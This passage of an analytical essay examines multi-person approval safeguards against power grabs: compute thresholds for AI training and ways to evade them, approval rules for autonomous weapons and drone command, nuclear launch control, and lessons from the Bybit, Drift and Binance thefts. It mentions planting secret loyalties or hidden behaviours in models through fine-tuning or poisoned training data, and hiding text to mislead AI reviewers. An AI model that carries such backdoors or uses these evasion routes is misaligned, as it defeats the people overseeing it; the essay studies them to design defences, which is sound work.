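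Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that required signatures only above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have let Anthropic train most of that year's models without any signatures.

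His colleague Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company trains more efficiently.

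On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. That seems right, so the strongest models might still have exceeded the threshold. But a key holder who reviewed only models above it would have missed others that also advanced the frontier.

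Any fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year (an invented rate), a model that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require about 10²⁵ in two years. Sastry and colleagues point out that the most capable models will probably still need the most compute, so a threshold that rises over time could keep covering them. A rising threshold would help if the danger came from being ahead of everyone else, but not if a certain level of ability was dangerous in anyone's hands, because more developers would reach that level each year without needing a signature.

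Many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, according to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). In the paper's hypothetical example, a technique saves very little compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. This slows the spread of dangerous abilities to very small projects, but it is less reassuring about a company that keeps its runs just below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

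In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Key holders could instead require new signatures at these limits, however little compute the model had used. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could stay above the loss limit and still make the model more capable in that stage.

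Distributed training creates a different problem because each operator may see only a small part of a run. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are much larger, but the method could eventually let a developer split a big run among data centers each too small to attract attention. FlexHEG receipts would help because they track partial results from chip to chip, wherever the chips are, but they could not count work done on chips without guarantee processors.

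A developer can also split the work into steps that each stay below the threshold. Ansari lists four loopholes that other researchers have identified:

- fine-tuning an existing model with a smaller run
- using a large model to teach a new one, which then needs less training
- training a small model and enlarging it afterwards
- giving a finished model more compute to think with when it answers

Ten runs of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, each starting from the previous run's weights, would total 9 × 10²⁶ operations, though no single run would reach 10²⁶. A rule that also counts the operations used to produce the starting weights would catch this. It would be harder to count a large model's contribution when its outputs are used to train a smaller model, because those outputs can look like ordinary text. Training thresholds don't cover extra compute used when a model answers, because that isn't training.

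Key holders could instead approve a company's total compute budget for AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its compute by workload, including the user, the model and the chip-hours, and publish how much went to making AI more capable. They concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million chips like those in the earlier example, 6% of a year's compute would be about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for almost 19 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Such a budget could therefore slow a company's research overall without ruling out a secret frontier run.

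Compute limits are even weaker against an executive who wants to plant a secret loyalty in a model, because fine-tuning a finished model might take only a few chips and a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

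## Requiring several approvals for military use of AI

Armed forces make three separate decisions about an autonomous weapon. They approve it for development and use, order it to take part in an operation, and authorize it to strike a target. Approving a weapon takes months or years, ordering an operation usually takes hours or days, and authorizing a strike may take seconds. It is easiest to require several approvals for a new weapon, but a coup depends on operational orders, such as an order to send forces to the parliament.

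### Approving a weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it.

| Official | Approves development | Approves fielding |
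|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Yes | Yes |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes | Yes |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Yes | No |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | No | Yes |

All three must agree each time, so each has a veto. Before development, they check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The weapon must also stop or prompt its operator for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they look at test results, operator training and how quickly engineers could reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

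In cases of urgent military need, any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The deputy secretary can then replace both rounds of approval with a single decision. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers.

Some weapons need no senior review. These include supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles, and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to abuse because it depends on how the military intends to use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate on their own and count as semi-autonomous only because of military policy. For example, Anduril's Altius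 drone can carry out a whole mission on its own, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision on each attack.

The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon autonomously without the senior approvals. However, if the only technical barrier is a software setting, a commander could ignore the rule. A safer design would prevent the drone from entering autonomous mode without a permission signed by the reviewers.

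Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive also does not apply to the CIA. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so an AI system that chose targets and assigned drones to them might escape review, even if it had more influence over a battle than any single drone. Forethought notes that nothing specifically regulates general-purpose AI in the military, although Claude reportedly helped with targeting in the war with Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, which would bring planning software under the same reviews.

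Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. The department was little more open by 2026, when DefenseScoop published *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes a government audit which found that a separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

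The reviewers may well stop an unreliable weapon, but they are a much weaker check on a president who wants a personally loyal force, because he appoints all of them and the three under secretaries work for his defense secretary.

### Whether the directive still stands

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops, including friendly fire.

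Forethought notes that the Defense Department can also rescind the directive at any time. A deputy secretary approved the 2023 version, so on paper one official could cancel the requirement that three officials agree before the military fields a new weapon.

The department could not cancel the review process if Congress wrote it into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require records of how weapons select targets and a way for operators to intervene. It was still a proposal in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill. The Pentagon had by then asked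 for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the testing office that would have to check the weapons.

As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would protect the approvals for new weapons but would not require several people to approve an operation.

### Two ways to command 10,000 drones

To keep one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons for a coup, Forethought suggests either dividing command of them among many junior officers or requiring several people to approve orders to a large force.

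Suppose a country has 10,000 armed drones and a coup would take 2,000 of them. If each junior officer commands 50, there are 200 officers, and a general attempting a coup needs at least 40 of them to join him. If each officer independently has a one in ten chance of obeying an illegal order, 20 would obey on average, and the chance that 40 or more would is about one in 59,000.

That protection depends heavily on the size of the groups. If each officer commanded 500 drones, there would be only 20 officers, and the general would have a 13% chance of getting the four needed. Armies will be tempted to form larger groups because a main attraction of autonomous drones is that one person can supervise many.

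It must also be hard for the general to get around an officer's refusal. If an infantry captain refuses an order, the general still has to persuade the captain's soldiers to follow someone else. Drones don't need persuading, and software could give them a new commander in a second. Reassigning drones should therefore require approval from people other than the general, at least when it would leave one officer with more than the usual 50.

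Suppose that the 10,000 drones act as one force under seven approvers. Forethought suggests that larger changes in objectives could need more approvals, and that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. The table gives one possible scale for the number of approvals, assuming that each approver would independently accept an improper order one time in ten.

| Order | Approvals needed | Chance of wrongful approval |
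|---|---|---|
| Move a patrol within an approved area | 2 of 7 | 15% |
| Enter a new area or attack a new kind of target | 4 of 7 | 0.27% |
| Operate inside the country | 6 of 7, with a possible court veto | About 1 in 156,000, before any veto |

A 15% risk is tolerable for patrols only if small orders cannot add up to a large one. Otherwise, two approvers could bring the force to the capital in 20 short moves. The software should measure each move from the last plan that four people approved, rather than from the drones' latest position.

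A court veto is weaker than a requirement for court approval, because under a veto the order goes ahead if the judges do nothing. If judges had two hours to object, plotters could cut the judges' phone lines and wait. Requiring a judge's approval for domestic operations would prevent this, but the requirement would also apply during an invasion, when the army would be operating inside the country and judges might be hard to reach.

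An exception for invasions would help, though a leader could falsely claim an invasion, much as President Yoon cited a threat from "anti-state forces" to justify martial law. Forethought raises the more speculative idea of completely banning the use of autonomous weapons against domestic citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any human insurrection.

The two designs seem similarly hard to abuse if the people in them are independent, but they fail differently. Six corrupt approvers would get all 10,000 drones, and nobody else would have any to resist them with. Forty corrupt officers would get 2,000, and the other 160 officers would still have 8,000. An army could combine the designs by giving each officer 50 drones and requiring several approvals for any order that brought more than 500 together. Plotters would then need the help of both approvers and officers.

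### Speed and lost radio contact

Neither design can require several approvals for every strike. A missile that travels at 300 meters per second and first appears 30 kilometers away arrives in 100 seconds. Approvers would have to set limits in advance on the targets, the area and the duration, and let the drones act within them. In a divided force, the officer in charge of the nearest drones could also react without asking anyone.

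Advance approval works less well when a battle departs from the plan. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The order should settle this beforehand, for example by letting the drones search within five kilometers for half an hour. If every such change needed four new signatures, an enemy could protect itself just by moving.

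Drones often lose radio contact. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their paths and identify targets after losing the signal. A drone can store a signed order and check the signatures without a connection, but it cannot receive a cancellation if the approvers change their minds.

An expiry time on orders limits the damage. If an order lapses after six hours, a drone that has received no renewal flies home, but an enemy who can jam its radio for six hours can then ground it. A two-day limit makes jamming less of a problem, but a drone might continue a canceled attack for two days. Forethought recommends a remote off-switch that would not depend on the AI behaving as intended. Its signal may not reach a jammed drone either, and the switch would be an obvious target for enemy hackers.

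Jamming can separate the approvers as well. If each of the seven has a 30% chance of being cut off, the army will fail to get four approvals 13% of the time and six approvals 67% of the time. A junior officer needs a link only to his own drones, so a force divided among junior officers should cope better with jamming, unless they have to wait for orders from a distant headquarters.

### A commander who appoints every approver

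A president who appointed all seven approvers would need only six loyalists to use the whole force at home, and he might find them in a few hours. Packing a divided force would take longer. If he could place two loyal officers a month, he would need 20 months to place the 40 required for a coup, and other people might notice. But he could start years ahead, and most officers might obey him anyway if they thought the order was legal.

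Including some approvers whom the president cannot appoint or dismiss would help more than just requiring more approvers. However, NSPM-11 requires the updated directive to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The word "lawful" may help an officer who refuses an illegal order, but a judge or an opposition legislator is outside that chain, so the update is unlikely to make either of them an approver.

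The company that supplies the AI could also serve as an outside approver. In its February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, Anthropic in effect used its contract to veto a whole category of use, but it could not approve or refuse individual operations.

In June, NSPM-11 required national security agencies to ensure that no company could block, disable or degrade an AI system American forces depended on. It also required them to end contracts, as far as the law allowed, with companies that repeatedly acted against its policies. The reported Starlink shutdown in Ukraine suggests that the government has a good reason for this. But if companies cannot withhold approval and the updated directive leaves out courts and legislators, all the remaining approvers will answer to the president.

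### Armed forces that check one another

Dividing command among officers resembles counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides the armed forces into separate organizations so that they check one another. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied counterbalancing in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She examined presidential guards, militarized police and militias outside the regular army's command.

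De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rival armed forces existed. Plotters in the army faced other armed people with their own reasons to resist. But having rival forces did not reliably discourage officers from attempting coups, and creating a new one could provoke an attempt by officers who resented it. Coup attempts were also more likely to turn into civil wars, because both sides had the means and incentive to keep fighting.

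Sudan, whose civil war began after the period De Bruin studied, illustrates both problems. President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly to protect himself from the army. The two forces jointly removed him in 2019 and went to war with each other in 2023.

Whether counterbalancing is worthwhile depends on how much worse a civil war is than a coup. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it lowers the chance that an attempted coup succeeds by 20 percentage points, raises the chance that the attempt becomes a civil war by five, and does not change the number of attempts. Counterbalancing is then worthwhile if a successful coup is more than a quarter as bad as a civil war. Forethought argues that leaders of an AI-enabled coup might stay in power indefinitely, which would strengthen the case for counterbalancing.

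It is less clear whether De Bruin's findings would apply to drones. If two rival forces bought drones that ran on the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model could control both forces' drones. Forethought therefore recommends using several suppliers whose AI comes from several developers, so that no single developer could subvert enough weapons for a coup. Drones could also make civil wars more likely or longer, because commanders who could keep fighting without losing soldiers might be slower to give up.

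A more basic limitation is that rulers usually create rival forces to protect themselves. The data mainly concern coups against a ruler, and a presidential guard would do little to stop a president who wants to close the parliament. To restrain the president, the separate forces would need commanders he could not freely replace, such as officials elected by their regions.

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The officials setting up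 the command report directly to Hegseth. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

The Autonomous Warfare Command's mission in the memo is mostly to build and supply drones, and each service will have its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating the command therefore does not mean that one officer will control every American drone. Common training and equipment could make the drones safer and cheaper, but if the services all depended on the same software and headquarters, they would be less able to check one another. Congress could use the legislation to limit how many drones one person may command.

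### Human control of nuclear launch

Several governments have promised to keep AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Peru on November 16, 2024, that humans should control the decision. The following month, Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defense act that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it set no penalty for ignoring the policy.

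The Biden administration had also barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing or carrying out those decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum behind that rule, along with its associated guidance, so the rule appears to have lapsed. The Senate committee's draft would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still let AI help choose targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

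None of these commitments requires more than one human. A president who orders a launch alone satisfies all of them, because they restrict only what a machine may decide. An American launch currently also needs several officers to carry it out, but this requirement comes from the two-person rule and the missile crews' voting system. If the Air Force automated most of the crews' work and left one officer to press a button, it could claim that a human was still in control, even though the other officers could no longer refuse. A stronger commitment would specify how many people must take part in carrying out the order.

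### The decision in Geneva

International rules on autonomous weapons could leave the same gap. Governments have discussed such rules under a UN weapons convention for 13 years and have disagreed even about which weapons count as autonomous. On November 21, 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

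The experts could require several people to approve an operation by a large autonomous force, but governments that have not agreed to binding rules seem unlikely to accept outside limits on how they command their own armies. Even a binding agreement might do little to prevent a coup, because the convention applies to armed conflicts, and a takeover that met no armed resistance might not count as one.

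## Making sure approvers know what they approve

On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though its wallet released money only after three people signed. All three signatures were genuine. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets because that is what their screens showed.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the theft. Bybit managed the wallet through a web page that belonged to another company's product, Safe. The attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page, which kept working normally for everyone else. When one of Bybit's signers used it, three things happened:

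1. The page showed the transfer that Bybit intended.
2. When the signer clicked to approve, the page sent a different instruction for signing.
3. Once the signer had signed, the page put the original details back, so the next signer probably also saw an ordinary transfer.

The attackers then submitted the hidden instruction with its three signatures. The instruction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with a program of their own, and they emptied the wallet without needing anyone else to sign.

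People who guard this much money often keep their keys on small devices with separate screens. Such a device would not have helped much, because it would have shown long strings of characters that few people can read. The clearest warning was a setting that had changed from 0 to 1, but Bybit had signed a legitimate instruction with the same setting in January.

Separate keys stop a thief who has stolen only one or two of them. They did not protect Bybit because all the signers relied on the same page to see what they were signing. Adding more signers would not have helped if they had used that page too. The effect is similar to having one superior control several key holders, except that the Bybit signers were honest.

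Suppose an outside director approves training runs on an AI company's dashboard. The chief executive may be unable to dismiss her, but if his staff write the software, they can show her a harmless run while her signature authorizes a different one. To be independent, an approver needs her own way of finding out what a request would do.

### Signatures collected in advance

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026, after attackers got hold of two signatures. Any two members of its five-person security council could hand control of the platform to someone else. Signed transactions on Solana normally expire quickly, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps them valid indefinitely. According to BlockSec (2026), the attackers used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign such transactions in advance. Drift itself blamed "targeted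 social engineering or transaction misrepresentation" in a statement quoted in The Market Periodical's *Solana-based Drift Protocol Blames $270 Million Hack on ‘Durable Nonce’*.

Quiver Crypto reports that Drift had adopted the 2-of-5 rule only on March 26, with no waiting period between approval and execution. The takeover needed two transactions, one second apart.

Drift's attackers seem to have deceived each signer separately, so a larger quorum would have made the theft harder. Requiring more signers would not have helped Bybit as long as they all used the same web page.

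### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have required second checks for decades, but the evidence that these prevent errors is weak. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always complied, but the second nurse checked independently for only 36 of these doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as a dose the first had just calculated.

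Where policy required a check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nurses skipped or did not complete only 231 of the required checks, leaving few doses for comparison, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The 36 independent checks are too few to show how well independent checking works.

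Nurses also chose to check 416 doses that did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, a significant difference. People may check more carefully when they have a reason to. But the nurses who asked for a check may also have been more careful to begin with.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Of the three good-quality studies the review identified, one found a significant benefit, another found none, and the third reported only how often nurses complied.

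Double-checking may also take a lot of staff time for each error it prevents. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. A check took 6.4 minutes on average in the children's hospital, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Combining the two figures, which come from different hospitals, gives about 124 hours of checking for each error prevented.

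Second checkers can look directly at a mistake and miss it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched staff treat children in mock emergencies and counted 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step during the check without noticing the error.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks and how hospitals have tried to improve compliance. Nurses commonly skipped checks because they were interrupted, had a heavy workload, had no second nurse available or believed the risk was low. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier findings that each checker may rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. An engineer asked to check a request from the chief executive is likely to hesitate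 even more.

### A second person in the cockpit

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, the European aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. In practice, a flight attendant came in whenever a pilot left.

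In 2016 the agency let airlines decide whether to keep the rule after assessing the risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped it. Critics argued that having a flight attendant take the pilot's place kept the cockpit door open longer, which could help a hijacker. A flight attendant also may not recognize a dangerous setting on the controls. Deliberate crashes are so rare that two years without one could not show whether the rule worked.

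A flight attendant could, however, have opened the door for the captain. Under the American nuclear two-person rule, the second person must understand the task well enough to notice a wrong step. But someone who knows less can still take a simple action, such as calling for help or stopping a process. A citizen or judge who cannot evaluate a training run could therefore have the power to pause it while an expert reviews it.

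### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 30% of bad requests, and both must approve a request, together they will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) as long as they judge independently. If the second always copies the first's decision, they will miss 30%, the same as one reviewer. If the second judges independently on half the requests and copies the first on the rest, they will miss 19.5%.

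Reviewers who never speak to each other may still miss the same things. Suppose that every reviewer catches the easy 60% of bad requests, and each has a 25% chance of catching any of the hard 40%. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, but two together miss 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 22.5%. A second reviewer with different expertise would help more, because a request that is hard for a lawyer to judge may be easy for an engineer.

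The quorum also matters. The last three rows of the table assume that all five key holders review the request independently.

| Arrangement | Share of bad requests approved |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 9% |
| Two reviewers, the second always follows the first | 30% |
| Two reviewers, 40% of bad requests are hard for both | 22.5% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 47% |
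| Any 3 of 5 | 16% |
| All 5 | 0.24% |

Under Drift's 2-of-5 rule, five fairly careful people would approve nearly half of all bad requests, because two mistakes are enough. A 3-of-5 rule would still approve more bad requests than a rule requiring approval from both of two independent reviewers. Extra key holders make it more likely that enough people will approve a bad request by mistake, unless a single refusal freezes the request until someone has investigated the reason.

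### More requests than people can read

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of problems as requests pile up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI, following 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

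The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

If human reviewers caught 70% of the bad changes they looked at, the fall in coverage alone would have lowered the share of all bad changes they caught from 62% to 48%. If only the reviewers who left comments had actually read the changes, that share would have fallen from 27% to 15%. But He and colleagues did not measure how many bad changes reviewers caught. A reviewer who approved without comment may have read carefully and found nothing wrong, and the AI reviewers may have caught problems that people missed.

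Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after an AI-written change. That is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents. The measures would also miss a well-hidden backdoor, because nobody undoes a change that seems to work. So although the study shows that human attention became scarcer, it doesn't establish how much protection the company lost.

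Similar signs appear in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzes public code from 224 organizations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed that gap. The rate for "fleet operators", a label that suggests people running many AI agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Public code may not reflect what companies do with their most sensitive systems.

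An AI company that sent 1,000 requests a day to a second person, at the hospital's 6.4 minutes each, would need about 13 people reviewing them full time. It will be tempted to automate the approvals, as cryptocurrency exchanges do for ordinary withdrawals. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that the money was in wallets that could pay out without human approval, because customers want their withdrawals quickly. The thieves got Binance's own systems to sign transactions they had written, without ever stealing the keys.

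No person could have approved every payment, since one of those wallets had handled more than 31 million transactions. But a company can limit how much an automated system may approve in an hour and require people to approve anything above that limit. An AI company could do the same for the compute or data that its systems release automatically.

### Showing approvers the real request

The most direct remedy for a screen that shows false information is a second screen that the attacker does not control. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, which infers some of Bybit's practices from outside, recommends checking each transaction with separate software on a separate computer. The signer would compare the transaction's digital fingerprint on that computer with the one on the signing device. *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) likewise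 calls for several independent channels.

For a training run, each key holder could download the code and data, calculate the fingerprint on her own machine and sign only if it matched the one in the request. Her device should compare the whole fingerprint, because many people comparing by eye will look only at the first and last few characters. If a fingerprint uses 16 possible symbols, an attacker needs about 4.3 billion tries on average to match the first four and last four characters, which is easy for a computer.

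Separate machines give less protection if they run the same software. Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, lost about $12.6 million on November 21, 2026, although moving its money was supposed to require 100 of 150 key holders (White, *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*). Chainflip said a flaw in another company's networking software let the attacker run code on key holders' machines and extract their shares of the key (Onchain Diary, *Chainflip*). Using two or three different programs would make such an attack harder, but they cost more to maintain and may still share some components.

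Approvers also need a plain statement of what a request will do, such as "this will let someone else control the wallet". Software should derive this statement from the request itself, because a dishonest requester could write a false one. This is much easier if the system accepts only a few kinds of request. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet was more flexible than it needed to be, and that a simpler one could have displayed every transaction in readable form. An AI company could similarly refuse requests to "run this script" and accept only specific ones, such as "open this model on this server until 6 p.m."

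That works well for access to weights, but less well for training. A request to "train the model on these 40,000 documents" may be accurate, but an approver can't tell from it that 250 of the documents plant a hidden behavior.

### Delays and expiry dates

A waiting period gives people time to notice what they have signed. A two-day delay at Drift could have let the council see that the pending transactions would hand over control of the platform, and cancel them. Approvals should also expire, so that nobody can save a signature for later. For example, the system could cancel an approved export of weights if it has not started within a day after its two-day delay ends.

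Delays help only if someone is watching, with software that shows the real request. According to Donnelly, the attacker spent about 37 hours preparing on public blockchains before robbing Binance, and rehearsed the takeover on his own wallets. Anyone could have seen this, but evidently nobody recognized it in time. A company should therefore make one person responsible for examining each pending request, preferably someone who did not approve it.

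### Planted tests

A company can measure its approvers' attention by sending them bad requests on purpose. These tests reveal more than an ordinary refusal rate, because the tester knows which requests the approvers should refuse. Airports test their luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a hospital exercise in which staff looked for planted problems with a patient's medicines. Only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy to the drug, 60% noticed a mismatch between the wristband and the medical record, and 63% noticed an expired drug. The typical participant carried out one of the seven steps in a proper double-check. Staff in such an exercise presumably expect problems, so they may notice less on an ordinary shift.

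The company should publish the share of planted requests that approvers catch, along with the number of tests, because a rate based on few tests is imprecise. If approvers catch 14 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. An outsider should design the tests, since a company that writes its own can make them easy.

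Planted tests also create a new risk, because an insider whose real attack is discovered could claim that it was a test. The tester should therefore give an outside key holder a sealed description of each test beforehand, and the system should discard a planted request even if everyone approves it.

Some of the tests should appear to come from the chief executive. An engineer who receives a strange order from the boss could then refuse it by saying it might be a test, which is much easier than accusing the boss of wrongdoing. But a test cannot show whether the engineer would still refuse after the chief executive confirmed the order in person and threatened dismissal.

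### Help from AI

AI systems can read far more than human approvers can, including every line of a long training script. If an AI reviewer and a person each catch 70% of bad requests independently, only 9% get through. But if the person sees the AI's "no problems found" first and defers to it, 30% get through, much as with the nurses who heard the answer before they checked. Approvers should record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This takes time, so it is realistic only for the small number of requests that matter most.

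AI reviewers from different suppliers are safer than copies of one model, but an attacker could still mislead several of them at once by hiding text in the request they all read. If two AI reviewers disagree, the request should go to a person who has time to find out why.

AI systems that review requests for approvers should also have as little access as possible. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance found its attackers had used the company's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers who worked on its wallets. An AI reviewer needs to read requests, but not to sign them or connect to the approvers' computers.

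## Handling emergencies, deadlock and attempts to remove the requirement

An approval rule has to work on a day when most of the key holders are out of reach. If each of five key holders is absent 10% of the time, a 3-of-5 rule blocks fewer than one proper request in a hundred. In a crisis that cuts phone lines, each holder might have a 50% chance of being unreachable, and the rule would then block half of proper requests. If the designer has not planned for this, somebody will improvise a workaround, which may stay in use after the crisis.

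### Acting in a hurry

The mildest remedy is to give each key holder a deputy. If each deputy is also unreachable half the time, independently of everyone else, the chance of a lock-out in the crisis falls from 50% to about 10%. But a requester who can approach either member of each pair has ten people to try instead of five. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of wrongful approval rises from 0.12% to 0.8%. The system should therefore reject a deputy's signature until the key holder has had a few hours to answer, and it should notify the key holder whenever the deputy signs. The leader should not choose the deputies either.

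Another option is a smaller quorum for a limited time, such as two of five for 24 hours. If each key holder had a 50% chance of being unavailable, the chance of a lock-out would be 19%. The chance of wrongful approval would be 2.3%, about twenty times the usual figure. That risk may be tolerable for actions the company can undo, such as moving compute to fight off a cyberattack. The smaller quorum should not be able to copy weights or change the list of key holders, because one day is long enough to do permanent harm.

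Some emergencies leave no time for even two signatures. An engineer who finds a security hole at three in the morning could close it immediately, and the system could then send the change to all five key holders for review. This works only if the change is reversible and the system undoes it unless a quorum approves it within, say, three days. Explicit approval is needed because busy reviewers would let nearly every change stand if silence counted as consent.

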